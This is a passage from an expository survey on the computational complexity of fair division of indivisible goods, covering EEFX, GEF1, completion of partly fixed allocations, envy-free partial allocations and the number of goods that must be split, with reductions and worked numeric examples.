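1. No bundle has eight or more goods, because the seven or more that remain would be worth at least 7K, which is more than 6K + B. There are 7q goods for q bundles, so each has exactly seven.
2. Every bundle contains a plain good. In a bundle of seven number goods, the six that remain after the removal would be worth more than 6K + 6B/4, since every number is larger than B/4.
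3. The plain good is the one removed, so the bundle is then worth 6K plus the sum of its numbers. That sum is at most B for every bundle, and since the numbers total qB, it is exactly B.

Because of the bounds on the numbers, each bundle then contains exactly three number goods, which form one of the triples. Conversely, any solution gives a certificate in which each bundle has one triple and four plain goods.

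With q = 2, B = 20 and K = 21, agent 1 holds a good worth 146. If the numbers are 6, 6, 7, 7, 7 and 7, she can imagine two bundles that each contain the numbers 6, 7 and 7 and are worth 146 after one good is removed. If the numbers are 6, 6, 6, 6, 7 and 9, the most even split leaves bundles worth 147 and 145 after the removal, so the allocation is not EEFX.

With K = B + 1, the largest value is 7B + 6, so each good is worth at most a small multiple of the numbers in the 3-Partition instance. Checking EEFX is therefore strongly NP-complete, even when all the agents are identical.

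### Why a single number does not settle the check

Under PROP, an agent can calculate a threshold once and then test any bundle by comparing its value with the threshold. This doesn't work for EEFX, because whether a bundle passes depends on which goods it contains as well as on its value.

Caragiannis and colleagues give an example with three identical agents and six goods worth 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 and 2. An agent who holds both goods worth 1 has a certificate, because the other goods form two pairs, each worth 2 after the removal of one good. An agent who holds a single good worth 2 has no certificate, although her bundle is worth just as much. The goods worth 1 are now among those to be divided into two bundles, and removing one of them lowers a bundle's value by only 1. However the goods are divided, at least one bundle is still worth more than 2 after its least valuable good is removed.

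*Achieving EF1 and Epistemic EFX Guarantees Simultaneously* (Akrami, Mahara and colleagues, 2026) shows that a more valuable bundle can even fail where a less valuable one passes. In an instance modelled on the paper's, one of three agents values ten goods at 29, 11, 11, 11, 10, 9, 9, 8, 8 and 1. Suppose she holds the goods worth 29 and 1, for a total of 30. She can imagine the other two agents holding {11, 10, 9, 9} and {11, 11, 8, 8}, which are each worth 30 without their least valuable good, so her bundle passes.

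If she instead holds the three goods worth 11 each, her bundle is worth 33 but has no certificate. The bundle with the good worth 29 can include at most one other good, since with two others it would be worth at least 37 after losing its least valuable good. The other bundle then has at least five of the goods worth 10, 9, 9, 8, 8 and 1, so it is worth at least 34 after the same removal, which is more than her 33.

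Two thresholds settle some cases from the bundle's value alone. The minimum EFX share (MXS) is the lowest value of any bundle for which the agent has a certificate, so every bundle worth less fails. Akrami and colleagues define the strong EEFX share as the lowest value such that every bundle worth at least that much passes. For bundles valued between the two, the agent has to look at the goods themselves.

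Both thresholds are hard to compute. Caragiannis and colleagues prove this for MXS, even with two identical agents, by a reduction from Balanced Partition, which asks whether a set of numbers can be split into two groups of equal size and equal sum. Given 2t numbers with sum 2T, the reduction creates a good worth 4T − x for each number x and an extra good worth 2T.

The number goods have similar, large values, so an EFX allocation must give each agent t of them. The first agent also gets the extra good, and her bundle is always worth at least as much as the second agent's. EFX requires the second agent's number goods to be worth at least as much as the first agent's. Because a smaller number means a more valuable good, the second agent's numbers must sum to at most T. Her bundle is worth 4tT minus that sum, so it is worth at least (4t − 1)T, with equality exactly when the numbers split into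 two groups of equal size and sum.

The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5 give goods worth 23, 22, 20 and 19, plus the extra good worth 12. The lower bundle can be {23, 19}, so the MXS is 42. The numbers 1, 1, 4 and 6 can't be split into two pairs with equal sums. They give goods worth 23, 23, 20 and 18, plus the extra good worth 12, and the MXS is 43.

With two agents, checking whether an allocation is EEFX takes one comparison per agent, while computing the MXS is NP-hard. Every EEFX allocation gives each agent at least her MXS, so the picking algorithm guarantees each agent her MXS without computing it.

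The hardness extends beyond the exact value of the MXS. *Polynomial Algorithms for Simultaneous Share-Based and Envy-Based Guarantees* (Akrami, Ashuri and Mehlhorn, 2026) considers the interval between the MXS and the larger residual maximin share. An agent's residual maximin share is the highest threshold t such that, after removing any k < n bundles each worth less than t to the agent, the remaining goods can always be split into n − k bundles each worth at least t to the agent.

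An algorithm that serves agents one after another could use any number between an agent's minimum EFX share (MXS) and her residual maximin share as her threshold. Because the threshold is at least the MXS, agents who reach it get their minimum EFX share. Because it is at most the residual maximin share, an agent who is still waiting can always divide what is left into bundles that she would accept. But for every fixed number of agents from three up, it is weakly NP-hard to find even one number in this interval. The strong EEFX share always lies in the interval, so computing that share is hard too.

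The same paper gives two ways around the obstacle. One algorithm finds an EF1 allocation that gives every agent at least 1 − ε times her MXS, for any ε between 0 and 1, in time polynomial in the input size and 1/ε. The other finds an EF1 allocation that gives every agent at least her full MXS, for any number of agents, in pseudo-polynomial time. For each agent, it also outputs a certified bundle worth no more than her own, which proves that she has at least her MXS. When values are small, this second algorithm runs in polynomial time, but checking EEFX is still hard.

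Akrami, Mahara and colleagues prove that an allocation that is both EF1 and EEFX always exists. They show that giving every agent at least her strong EEFX share is compatible with EF1. Their proof gives only an exponential-time algorithm, and they leave open whether a polynomial-time one exists, even for four agents.

The pairwise maximin share (PMMS) also has an epistemic version. Feldman, Fiat and colleagues (2026) prove in *Epistemic Pairwise Maximin Share* that an allocation satisfying it exists for three agents and for any number of agents of two types. A certificate isn't enough to check an allocation quickly against this standard, because each comparison involves a maximin share, which is hard to compute.

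### Comparing groups of agents

Checking can also be hard when everyone sees the whole allocation, if the standard compares groups of agents. *Almost Group Envy-free Allocation of Indivisible Goods and Chores* (Aziz and Rey, 2019) studies group envy-freeness up to one good (GEF1). Take two groups of equal size, and suppose the first traded its goods for the second group's and divided them among its members. The first group has a complaint if some division would leave none of its members worse off than now and at least one better off, even after each gives up the best good in her new bundle. An allocation is GEF1 if no group has a complaint against any other group. When both groups have one member, this is the EF1 condition.

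A complaint is a short proof that an allocation is not GEF1, so checking GEF1 is in coNP, as is checking Pareto optimality. Aziz and Rey prove that checking GEF1 is coNP-complete, whether the items are all goods, all chores or a mixture.

A small instance with four agents shows the difficulty. Alice and Bob each hold one good that is worth nothing to the other. Carol and Dan hold the remaining goods, and the letters in the top row show who holds each good.

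| | a (Alice) | b (Bob) | c1 (Carol) | c2 (Carol) | d1 (Dan) | d2 (Dan) | three number goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 25 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2, 4, 6 |
| Bob | 0 | 26 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 2, 4, 6 |

Carol and Dan hold the number goods, divided between them in any way. Carol values only c1 and Dan values only d1. Neither can belong to a group with a complaint, because giving up the best good would leave them with nothing of value.

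Alice has no complaint on her own, because if she took over Carol's or Dan's goods and gave up the one worth 20, she would have at most 12. The same is true of Bob. But if Alice and Bob together take over both Carol's and Dan's goods, Alice can have c1, d1 and the number good worth 6. After giving up a good worth 20, she has 26, which is more than 25. Bob gets c2, d2 and the number goods worth 2 and 4. He also has 26 after giving up a good worth 20, and is no worse off than before. The allocation is therefore EF1 but not GEF1.

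If the number goods are worth 2, 2 and 8 instead, the complaint fails. Alice and Bob each need number goods worth at least 6, because all the number goods have even values. The total is 12, so each must get exactly 6, but no selection of 2, 2 and 8 sums to 6. Against any other group, at least one of the two would end up with less than they have now. The allocation is therefore GEF1.

With a longer list of doubled numbers, and large enough values in place of the 20s, a complaint exists exactly when the Partition instance has a solution, so the problem is hard with four agents. To get hardness with small values, we can replace Alice and Bob with q agents, replace Carol and Dan with another q agents, and use the numbers of a 3-Partition instance. Each agent on the first side values one special good held by each agent on the second side and needs all q of these goods, so a group smaller than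 q has no complaint. The whole group has one exactly when the numbers form q triples of equal sum.

Finding a GEF1 allocation is easy when agents have identical valuations. Aziz and Rey prove that every EFX allocation is then also GEF1, so the greedy rule produces one. A GEF1 allocation of goods also always exists when agents have different additive valuations. Aziz and Rey cite Vincent Conitzer and colleagues, who find such allocations in pseudo-polynomial time.

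## How hard is it to complete an allocation that is partly fixed?

A will may assign the house to one child and leave the furniture unassigned, and a university may have to place some students in compulsory courses before it allocates the remaining places. HV, Igarashi and Vaish (2024), in *Fair and Efficient Completion of Indivisible Goods*, call the task of allocating the rest the completion problem. Each agent starts with a set of fixed goods, possibly empty, that nobody may take away. The problem is to decide whether all the remaining goods can be allocated so that the final bundles, including the fixed goods, are fair.

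The main standard here is envy-freeness up to one good (EF1). Round-robin always produces an EF1 allocation from scratch, but a partly fixed allocation may have no EF1 completion. *The Complexity of Extending Fair Allocations of Indivisible Goods* (Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three goods. Alice holds a good worth 0 to her and 10 to Bob, Bob holds a good worth 0 to him and 10 to Alice, and both value the unallocated good at 1. If Alice gets the unallocated good, EF1 lets Bob ignore the good he values at 10, but he still values the rest of her bundle at 1 and his own at 0. If Bob gets it, Alice envies him in the same way.

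A weaker standard is proportionality up to one good (PROP1). It requires that each of the n agents either has at least 1/n of her value for all the goods or would reach that share by adding one good from another agent's bundle.

### Two identical agents

When two agents have identical valuations, a simple rule finds an EF1 completion whenever one exists. The rule goes through the open goods in any order and gives each to the agent whose bundle, including her fixed goods, is currently worth less.

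If Alice ends up with the less valuable bundle and Bob received any open goods, she does not envy him once she ignores the last one he received, by the same argument as for the greedy rule. The completion is then EF1.

Suppose Bob received no open goods, so Alice has all of them, and she would still envy him after removing the best good from his bundle. Any other completion would give her no more than she has now and leave Bob with all his fixed goods, so she would still envy him whichever good she removed. Hence no EF1 completion exists.

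For example, suppose that Bob holds goods worth 10 and 6, Alice holds nothing, and the open goods are worth 3 and 2. Even if Alice gets both open goods, her bundle is worth 5, while Bob's is worth 6 without its best good, so no completion is EF1. If there is a third open good worth 4, giving Alice all three brings her to 9, and the completion is EF1.

The same rule works for PROP1. If Alice gets every open good and still cannot reach half the total value by adding the best good in Bob's bundle, then no other completion helps, because it would give her at most the same goods, and any open good she could add from Bob's bundle is one she already has here. HV and colleagues prove that both problems are in P with a two-stage procedure that first gives open goods to the agent who falls short of the standard and then lets the agents take turns.

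### Two different agents, or three identical ones

HV and colleagues prove that both problems are NP-complete for two agents whose valuations differ. For EF1, they start from a Partition instance whose numbers sum to 2T, with none above T. Each number becomes an open good that both agents value at that number. Each agent also holds a fixed good worth 0 to its holder and T to the other agent.

No open good is worth more than T, so each agent does best to ignore the fixed good in the other's bundle. EF1 then requires Alice to value her open goods at least as much as Bob's, and Bob to value his at least as much as hers. Both therefore get open goods worth exactly T, and an EF1 completion exists exactly when the numbers can be split into two sets with equal sums. EF1 is normally easy to achieve because each agent may ignore one good in the other's bundle, but here ignoring the fixed good leaves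 no allowance for a gap between the open goods.

The problem is just as hard with three identical agents. Suppose that agent 3 holds two goods worth T each, agents 1 and 2 hold nothing, and the open goods are worth 2T in total. Removing one good from agent 3's bundle leaves at least T, so agents 1 and 2 each need at least T. Both can reach T only if the open goods split into two groups worth exactly T each, and any such split gives an EF1 completion.

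If the open goods are worth 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4, then T is 15, and giving {8, 7} to one agent and {6, 5, 4} to the other is a valid completion. Giving each good in this order to the agent whose bundle is worth least produces bundles worth 17 and 13. This rule never fails for two identical agents, but with three it can fail to find a valid completion when one exists.

For PROP1, HV and colleagues give agents 1 and 2 a fixed good each, worth an amount a that is at least as large as the value of any open good. Agent 3 holds many tiny goods worth T + 4a in total. A third of the total value of all goods is then T + 2a. Agents 1 and 2 each have a, and under PROP1 each can count one more good, worth at most a, so each again needs exactly T from the open goods.

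With many identical agents, both problems are strongly NP-complete. The proofs reduce from 3-Partition, which asks whether 3q numbers can be split into q triples that each sum to B. Each number becomes an open good, and only the last of the q + 1 agents holds fixed goods.

- For EF1, the last agent holds two goods worth B each. Every other agent needs at least B, and the open goods are worth qB in total, so each must get exactly B.
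- For PROP1, the last agent holds one good worth B and (q + 1)B goods worth 1 each. All the goods are worth 2(q + 1)B, so each agent's proportional share is 2B. Every other agent can add the good worth B and so needs exactly B from the open goods.

Because of the bounds on the numbers, any bundle of open goods worth B is a triple. With q = 2 and B = 20, the last agent in the PROP1 version holds one good worth 20 and 60 goods worth 1 each, and each agent's share is 40.

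The completion problem can therefore be hard even when all values are small, but only if the number of agents can grow. For a fixed number of agents, the dynamic programme for envy-freeness (EF) must start from the values of the fixed bundles instead of from 0, and must record the good that each agent values most in each bundle.

### When the fixed part is already fair

HV and colleagues also show that an EF1 completion always exists when the fixed allocation is EF1 and contains no ring of agents in which each envies the next. One can then order the agents so that each comes before anyone she envies, and allocate the remaining goods by round-robin in that order.

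Suppose there are two agents, Ann and Ben, and Ann picks first, so she does not envy Ben's new goods. She may envy his fixed goods, but only up to one good. Ben does not envy Ann's fixed goods, and he envies her new goods by at most one good. Each agent therefore needs to ignore at most one good in total.

Identical agents can never form such a ring, so any EF1 allocation among them can be completed. In the hard instance with three identical agents, the fixed allocation is not EF1, because one agent holds two valuable goods and the others hold nothing. The hard instance for two different agents starts from an EF1 allocation in which Alice and Bob envy each other.

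There is no such guarantee for envy-freeness up to any good (EFX), even if the fixed allocation is envy-free. In an example from Deligkas and colleagues, two identical agents each hold a good worth 1, and the unallocated good is worth 2. Whoever gets it has a bundle worth 2 even without the smaller good, so the other agent, whose bundle is worth 1, still envies them. If no goods were fixed, giving one agent the good worth 2 and the other agent the rest would be EFX.

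### Simpler valuations and other standards

EF1 completion is still NP-complete when every value is 0 or 1. HV and colleagues reduce from equitable colouring, which was also used to prove that deciding whether an EF allocation exists is hard for such values. The unallocated goods are the vertices of the graph, and each colour must cover t of them. Each edge has an agent who approves its two endpoints. Each colour has an agent who approves every vertex and also the t + 1 goods already allocated to one further agent.

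Each colour agent needs t approved goods to satisfy EF1 towards the further agent, so the colour agents take all the points, t each, and the link agents get nothing. If a colour agent held both ends of a link, that link's agent would still envy the colour agent after ignoring one good. Each colour agent therefore holds at most one end of any link, so the bundles form an equitable colouring.

PROP1 completion is easy for 0/1 values, because the network-flow algorithm that decides PROP existence can also take fixed goods into account.

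The same algorithm works for the maximin share (MMS), the most an agent can secure by dividing the goods into n bundles and receiving the worst one. When some goods are fixed, HV and colleagues define this share by letting her add only the open goods to the existing bundles and judge every resulting bundle by her own values.

They also study lexicographic valuations, in which an agent values each good more than all the goods she ranks below it combined. Every allocation is then PROP1, because an agent's favourite good is worth more than half her total, and she either has it or can add it. EF1 completion stays NP-complete, since EF1 forbids anyone from holding two goods that another agent ranks above all of her own. Because the values double from one rank to the next, they become very large, and HV and colleagues leave open whether the problem is strongly NP-hard when the input lists them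 as numbers.

MMS completion takes polynomial time for lexicographic valuations, although the answer may be no even with two agents:

| | f1 (Alice holds) | f2 (Bob holds) | g1 (open) | g2 (open) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 2 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Bob | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Alice would add g2 to her own bundle and g1 to Bob's. The bundles are then worth 6 and 9 to her, so her share is 6. Bob would put both open goods with f2, because f1 alone is worth 8 to him, and his share is 7. To get their shares, Alice needs at least one open good and Bob needs both.

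With general additive valuations, deciding whether an MMS completion exists is NP-hard even for two agents, although cut and choose always gives both their shares when nothing is fixed. The proof is again a reduction from Partition. Alice and Bob each hold a fixed good that is worth nothing to its owner and 1/2 to the other. Each number in the Partition instance becomes an open good that both value at that number. If the numbers are 8, 7, 6, 6 and 5, the most even split is 15 to 17. Alice's share is 15.5, because she can divide the goods so that Bob's fixed good is in the smaller group, and Bob's share is 15.5 for the same reason. But in any completion one of them gets at most 15, since their own fixed good adds nothing. If the numbers can be split equally, each agent's share is half their sum and both can get it.

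No fixed fraction of the share can be guaranteed either. HV and colleagues construct instances in which agent i thinks that only the first i agents need open goods, because the others are already rich. With four agents and 12 open goods, the agents expect 12, 6, 4 and 3 goods, 25 in all. As agents are added, the total they expect grows in proportion to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which has no upper limit, while the number of goods stays the same.

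The table gives their results for these standards with and without Pareto optimality (PO). A completion counts as PO only if no other allocation improves on it, even one that moves the fixed goods.

| completion problem | 0/1 values | lexicographic | any additive values |
|---|---|---|---|
| EF1 | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| PROP1 | polynomial | always exists | NP-complete |
| MMS | polynomial | polynomial | NP-hard |
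| EF1 and PO | NP-complete | left open | NP-hard |
| PROP1 and PO | polynomial | polynomial | NP-hard |
| MMS and PO | polynomial | left open | left open |

In the 0/1 case, an allocation is PO if every good that anyone approves goes to someone who approves it. If the fixed allocation meets this condition, a completion that is both MMS and PO always exists.

Maximising Nash welfare gives an EF1 and PO allocation when no goods are fixed, but it can fail to give an EF1 completion when some are. Suppose agent 3 holds four fixed goods that agents 2 and 3 approve. Agents 1 and 2 approve two of the open goods, and only agent 2 approves the other two. Nash welfare is highest when agents 1 and 2 get two open goods each, but agent 2 then has a value of 2 and values agent 3's bundle at 3 after one good is removed. Moving one good from agent 1 to agent 2 makes the completion EF1.

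### Few open goods or few recipients

Deligkas and colleagues study how hard it is to reach full envy-freeness when all but k goods are already allocated. With n agents there are nᵏ possible completions, which is 10¹⁵ for five open goods and 1,000 agents. They prove that the problem is W[1]-hard in k, even if there are also few kinds of goods, so the exponent in the running time probably has to grow with k.

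The proof encodes the search for a clique, a set of points that are all linked to each other, with one point from each of q colours. Each point and each link has an agent, and each colour and each pair of colours has an open good, so q = 5 gives only 15 open goods. The good for a pair of colours must go to the agent of a link between those colours. This makes the agents for the link's two ends envious, and only the goods for their colours can remove that envy. The points whose agents receive the colour goods therefore form a clique.

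The fixed goods must distinguish the agents in a large group of N while using few kinds of goods. Agent x of the group holds x goods of one kind, which she values at 2x + 1 each, and 2N² − x² − x goods of another kind, which she values at 1 each. Her own bundle is worth 2N² + x² to her, and agent y's is worth 2N² + 2xy − y², which is (x − y)² less. Each agent therefore prefers her own bundle to any other in the group, and would not envy another agent who received one more good worth 1 to her.

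The problem becomes tractable if there are both few open goods and few agent types. The algorithm first tries every way to give goods to agents who start out envious. After that, members of any type with more than k agents can take only goods that are worthless to them, because if one member received something the type values, every other member would need as much, and there are not enough goods. The algorithm then tries every way to serve the smaller types and uses matching to assign the remaining bundles to members of the larger ones. The number of cases depends only on k and the number of types.

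Sometimes only two agents can receive the remaining goods, as when a company has many open tasks but only two new employees to take them. Deligkas and colleagues prove that this case is strongly NP-hard, whereas dividing goods between two agents from scratch is hard only when the values are large. The difference comes from the other agents, who receive none of the remaining goods but can still become envious. In the proof, the goods are the points of a network, and one recipient must take a set number of them. For each link, another agent tolerates the recipient having either end, but not both. The recipient must therefore choose points with no links between them.

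If there are also few kinds of goods, the unknowns are how many goods of each kind each recipient gets, and Lenstra's method for linear inequalities in whole numbers solves the problem.

Boehmer and Kreisel (2026), in *Fair Allocation with Initial Utilities*, study agents who start with unequal amounts of well-being rather than with fixed goods. One of their examples is an Indian charity that can phone only some of the new mothers in its health programme and wants to bring the less engaged ones up to the level of the others. An agent compares her starting level plus the value of her bundle with another agent's starting level plus the value of that agent's bundle, less one good. Envy towards someone who receives nothing does not count.

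An EF1 allocation may then not exist even when the goods are identical. Suppose Alice starts at 10 and values each of four goods at 10, while Bob starts at 1 and values each at 3. If Alice gets any good, Bob needs at least three to satisfy EF1, so she can get only one. She then has 20 but values Bob's position at 21 even after ignoring one of his goods. If Bob gets all four, her envy is larger still.

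Deciding whether an EF1 allocation exists in this model is NP-complete even when values are small, but it can be done in polynomial time if the number of agents is also fixed. Boehmer and Kreisel propose a weaker standard that a form of round-robin always meets. The agents with the lowest starting level pick first, and others join once those already picking have caught up with them.

### When goods may stay unassigned

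In all the problems so far, every open good must be allocated. *How to Resolve Envy by Adding Goods* (Bentert, Bredereck and colleagues, 2025) drops this requirement and studies whether adding goods from a pool to the fixed allocation can make it envy-free.

If the pool has unlimited copies of each good, the problem is in P. Agents who value the goods in different proportions can always end their envy. Suppose Alice values a pear at 2 and an apple at 1, and Bob values both at 1. Giving Alice a pear and Bob an apple reduces Alice's envy by 1 without changing Bob's. Giving Alice a pear and Bob two apples reduces Bob's envy by 1 without changing Alice's. Agents with identical valuations may be unable to end their envy, for example if the only good already allocated is worth 1 and every good in the pool is worth 2.

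Limited supplies make the problem hard. *Resolving Envy by Adding Goods with Bounded Supply* (Lin, Fertin and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for 0/1 values, the problem is in P for any number of agents with copies of a single kind of good, but NP-complete with two kinds.

Giving each copy to the agent whose bundle is currently worth least to her can leave envy that another allocation would avoid, even when there is only one kind of good to allocate. Suppose two copies are available. Agent 1 values her own bundle at 5, agent 2's at 0 and each copy at 1, while agent 2 values her own bundle at 8, agent 1's at 20 and each copy at 10. The rule gives both copies to agent 1, although only agent 2 is envious and two copies would satisfy her. Another algorithm avoids this by computing, whenever one agent might envy another, the minimum difference in their numbers of copies that prevents the envy. It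 then finds the smallest numbers of copies that meet all these minimums.

Lin and colleagues also prove that the problem is weakly NP-complete for two identical agents when one of them holds a single good and the pool has one copy of each good. If Alice holds a good worth 8 and the pool has goods worth 7, 6, 5 and 3, the total is odd, so at least one good must be left out. Leaving out the 3 works, because 8 + 5 = 7 + 6. The simple rule above finds an EF1 completion for two identical agents, but exact equality requires searching the subsets of the pool.

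If nothing is fixed, giving nobody anything is envy-free, so the question becomes how much one can assign without envy. Leaving goods out can help a great deal. Ten employees cannot share 11 identical laptops without envy, but they can if one laptop stays in the cupboard. Bredereck, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, in *Computing Efficient Envy-Free Partial Allocations of Indivisible Goods*, consider four measures of how much an allocation achieves:

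- the total number of goods assigned;
- the smallest number of goods that any agent gets;
- the sum of the agents' values for their own bundles;
- the value of the worst-off agent.

For identical agents, it is strongly NP-hard to decide whether an envy-free allocation scores at least 1 on any of these measures. The proof turns a 3-Partition instance into an allocation problem with 3q + 1 agents. Each number e becomes a good worth B + e, and there are 2q + 1 large goods worth 4B each.

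Suppose an envy-free allocation assigns at least one good. Since the agents are identical and every good has positive value, all their bundles must have the same positive value. There are only 3q number goods for 3q + 1 agents, so some agent has a large good and every bundle must be worth at least 4B. The total value of the goods is exactly 4B per agent, so every good must be assigned. The large goods fill 2q + 1 bundles by themselves. The other q agents must each reach 4B with number goods, which takes exactly three whose numbers sum to B.

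With q = 2 and B = 20, there are seven agents and five goods worth 80 each. The numbers 6, 6, 7, 7, 7 and 7 add six goods worth 26, 26, 27, 27, 27 and 27, and two agents can each take goods worth 26 + 27 + 27 = 80. For the numbers 6, 6, 6, 6, 7 and 9, no such triples exist, and the only envy-free allocation gives everyone nothing. Allowing goods to be left out does not help in these instances, because an envy-free allocation that assigns any good must assign them all.

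With 0/1 values, a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a target of 1 is reachable for each of the four measures. For higher targets, the problem stays easy only for the value of the worst-off agent. To give every agent a value of at least t, it is enough to give each exactly t goods she approves, since nobody then holds more than t goods and there is no envy. A matching algorithm with t copies of each agent finds such an allocation or shows that none exists. For the other three measures the problem becomes NP-hard, although total value and total number of goods still have fast algorithms when the target is small. If each agent can value a good at 0, v or u, for any fixed 0 < v < u, deciding whether 1 is reachable is strongly NP-hard for every measure.

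## Does it help to split a few goods?

A group that can't divide its goods without envy can leave some unassigned, but few families would keep a house empty when they could own it jointly. Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi give the example of two siblings who inherit three houses. Neither is likely to accept a division that is fair "except for one house", or a lottery over who gets two. Joint ownership can make the division exactly fair, but it is inconvenient, so Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi look for the smallest number of goods that must be split. They assume that an agent who owns 40% of a good gets 40% of her value for it.

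### Cutting a line of goods

For n identical agents, n − 1 splits are always enough to give everyone an equal share. Lay the goods end to end on a line, each as long as its value, and cut the line into n pieces of equal length. Each of the n − 1 cuts passes through at most one good.

For example, three identical agents share goods worth 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4. The total is 30, so the cuts fall at 10 and 20. The first agent gets the 8 and two sevenths of the 7. The second gets the rest of the 7 and five sixths of the 6. The third gets the 5, the 4 and the remaining sixth of the 6. Each bundle is worth 10, and two goods are split.

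One split would have been enough here. If one agent has the 7, another has the 5, and the last has the 6 and the 4, then splitting the 8 into parts worth 3 and 5 for the first two agents brings everyone to 10. Some instances need both splits. If three siblings inherit two equally valuable houses, each is entitled to two thirds of a house, so nobody can own a whole one and both houses must be split.

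Three identical agents can always divide the goods fairly by splitting at most two of them. Deciding whether they can do so without splitting any is NP-complete, while deciding whether one split is enough takes polynomial time.

### Deciding whether one split is enough

Bismuth, Makarov and colleagues (2022) prove in *Uniform Machines Scheduling with Bounded Splittable Jobs* that, for any fixed number n ≥ 3 of identical agents, a polynomial-time algorithm decides whether splitting n − 2 goods is enough.

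They first show that only the most valuable goods need to be split. Suppose the three agents split the 5 instead, so that one has the 8 and a part of the 5 worth 2, another has the 7 and a part of the 5 worth 3, and the third has the 6 and the 4. The owner of the 8 can take the whole 5 and give the owner of the 7 a part of the 8 worth 3 in exchange. All bundles keep their value, and the split good is now the 8.

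With three agents, the algorithm can therefore set aside the most valuable good and check whether the others fit, unsplit, into three bundles worth at most C each, where C is a third of the total value. If they do, splitting the good set aside fills the gaps exactly, because the gaps add up to its value. That total is at least M, the value of the most valuable remaining good.

This spare room makes the problem tractable. The algorithm works as follows:

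1. For each agent in turn, run an approximation scheme that keeps her bundle at or below C and makes the larger of the other two bundles as small as possible, up to a factor 1 + ε. If that bundle is worth at most C, the answer is yes.
2. If this fails for all three agents, any valid packing has at least two nearly full bundles, meaning bundles worth more than C/(1 + ε). With only one such bundle, the scheme would have succeeded when it fixed that bundle's owner.
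3. Count the big goods, those worth almost exactly M. If their number is not of the form 3k − 1, the answer is no.
4. Give one agent the k − 1 most valuable big goods and all the small goods, and check that her bundle is worth at most C.
5. Decide whether the other 2k big goods can be divided into two groups of k, each worth at most C.

Steps 3 and 4 rely on a structural result about packings with two nearly full bundles. Almost all the spare room is then in the third bundle, so any good worth noticeably less than M could move there from a nearly full bundle without making the third nearly full. If the move left only one nearly full bundle, step 1 would have found that packing, so the moves can continue until the two nearly full bundles contain only big goods. Bismuth and colleagues then use swaps and a counting argument to show that these are the least valuable big goods, and that each nearly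 full bundle has exactly one more big good than the third.

Step 5 looks like Partition, with almost no room for error. The algorithm avoids this difficulty by replacing each value with its shortfall from the most valuable good in the group. Suppose there are three goods worth 1,000,000 each, two worth 999,999 each and one worth 999,996. The total is 5,999,994, so C is 1,999,998. After one good worth 1,000,000 is set aside, five big goods remain, so k is 2. One agent gets another good worth 1,000,000, and the other four goods must form two pairs.

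Their shortfalls are 0, 1, 1 and 4, which total 6. A pair is worth at most C if its shortfalls add up to at least 2, so the other pair's add up to at most 4. Only the pairing of {0, 4} with {1, 1} satisfies this. The limit of 4 is a third above the average pair's shortfall of 3, whereas in the original values the limit is one part in two million above the average pair.

With three agents, this margin is always at least a third, so a rough approximation is enough to give an exact answer. The algorithm runs the approximation twice, limiting one group and then the other. If both runs fail, no valid division exists, because both groups would have to be above average, which is impossible.

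For more agents, the algorithm sets aside the n − 2 most valuable goods and again looks for two nearly full bundles. The method also works for agents with identical valuations but unequal entitlements, such as three heirs entitled to a half, a quarter and a quarter of an estate.

### Why fewer splits are hard

If at most n − 3 goods may be split, the problem is NP-complete for every fixed n ≥ 3, even for identical agents. Bismuth and colleagues prove this by reduction from Balanced Partition, the problem of deciding whether 2k numbers with sum 2T can be divided into two groups of equal size and equal sum.

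For four agents and one split good, the reduction creates a good worth 2T − x for each number x, and 2k − 1 further goods worth 2T each. Every agent is entitled to (2k − 1)T. If the numbers can be divided into two sets of k with equal sums, two agents each take the k goods for one set, which are worth exactly (2k − 1)T. The other two divide the goods worth 2T equally, splitting only one of them.

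Conversely, suppose one split is enough. The split good can be one of those worth 2T, which leaves 4k − 2 whole goods.

- No agent has more than k of them, since k + 1 goods are worth at least 2kT.
- An agent with exactly k must have number goods whose numbers add up to at least T, or her bundle would be worth too much.
- The numbers add up to 2T, so at most two agents can have k whole goods. To place all 4k − 2, exactly two agents must have k and the others k − 1.

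The two agents with k whole goods therefore hold all the number goods, and their numbers form a balanced split.

For instance, the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5 give goods worth 11, 10, 8 and 7, plus three worth 12, and each agent needs 18. Two agents can take the bundles {11, 7} and {10, 8}, and the other two can share the three goods worth 12 equally by splitting one of them. The numbers 1, 1, 4 and 6 give goods worth 11, 11, 8 and 6, plus three worth 12. Giving each agent 18 then requires splitting two goods.

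For n agents and s ≥ 1 splits, the construction replaces the goods worth 2T with goods worth (n − 2)T/(n − 2 − s). The denominator is zero at s = n − 2, so the construction fails at the same number of splits where the polynomial-time algorithm starts to apply.

When the number of agents is part of the input, the problem is strongly NP-hard for any fixed number of splits, by a reduction from 3-Partition. When the number of agents is fixed, it is only weakly NP-hard, since a dynamic programme solves it quickly if the values are small.

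Random instances usually need few splits. Bismuth and colleagues tested 10 to 15 goods and two to ten identical agents. In more than 74% of the settings, splitting n/2 goods was enough to make all the bundles equal.

### Split goods and sharings

The number of split goods does not reflect how many people own each one, so a good with r owners is also counted as r − 1 sharings. Suppose houses worth 22, 7, 4 and 3 go to three partners, one entitled to half the total value and the others to a quarter each. One solution splits only the most valuable house, into parts worth 18, 2 and 2, which makes one split good but two sharings. Placing the goods in a line and cutting it among n partners produces at most n − 1 sharings.

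With identical agents, deciding whether n − 2 split goods suffice takes polynomial time, but deciding whether n − 2 sharings suffice is NP-complete.

A reduction from Partition shows that the problem is NP-hard for three agents and one sharing. The reduction takes numbers that add up to 2T and creates a good for each number, a good worth 3T and a good worth 7T. Each agent is entitled to 4T, so the largest good needs at least two owners, which uses up the only sharing. The third agent therefore gets only whole goods. The number goods are worth only 2T together, so she needs the good worth 3T and number goods worth exactly T. An allocation with one sharing therefore exists exactly when the numbers can be split into two sets with equal sums.

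If three agents may share the good worth 7T, we can give each agent 4T without solving a Partition instance. One agent takes the good worth 3T and a part of the largest good worth T, another takes all the number goods and a part worth 2T, and the third takes the remaining part, worth 4T.

### Agents with different valuations

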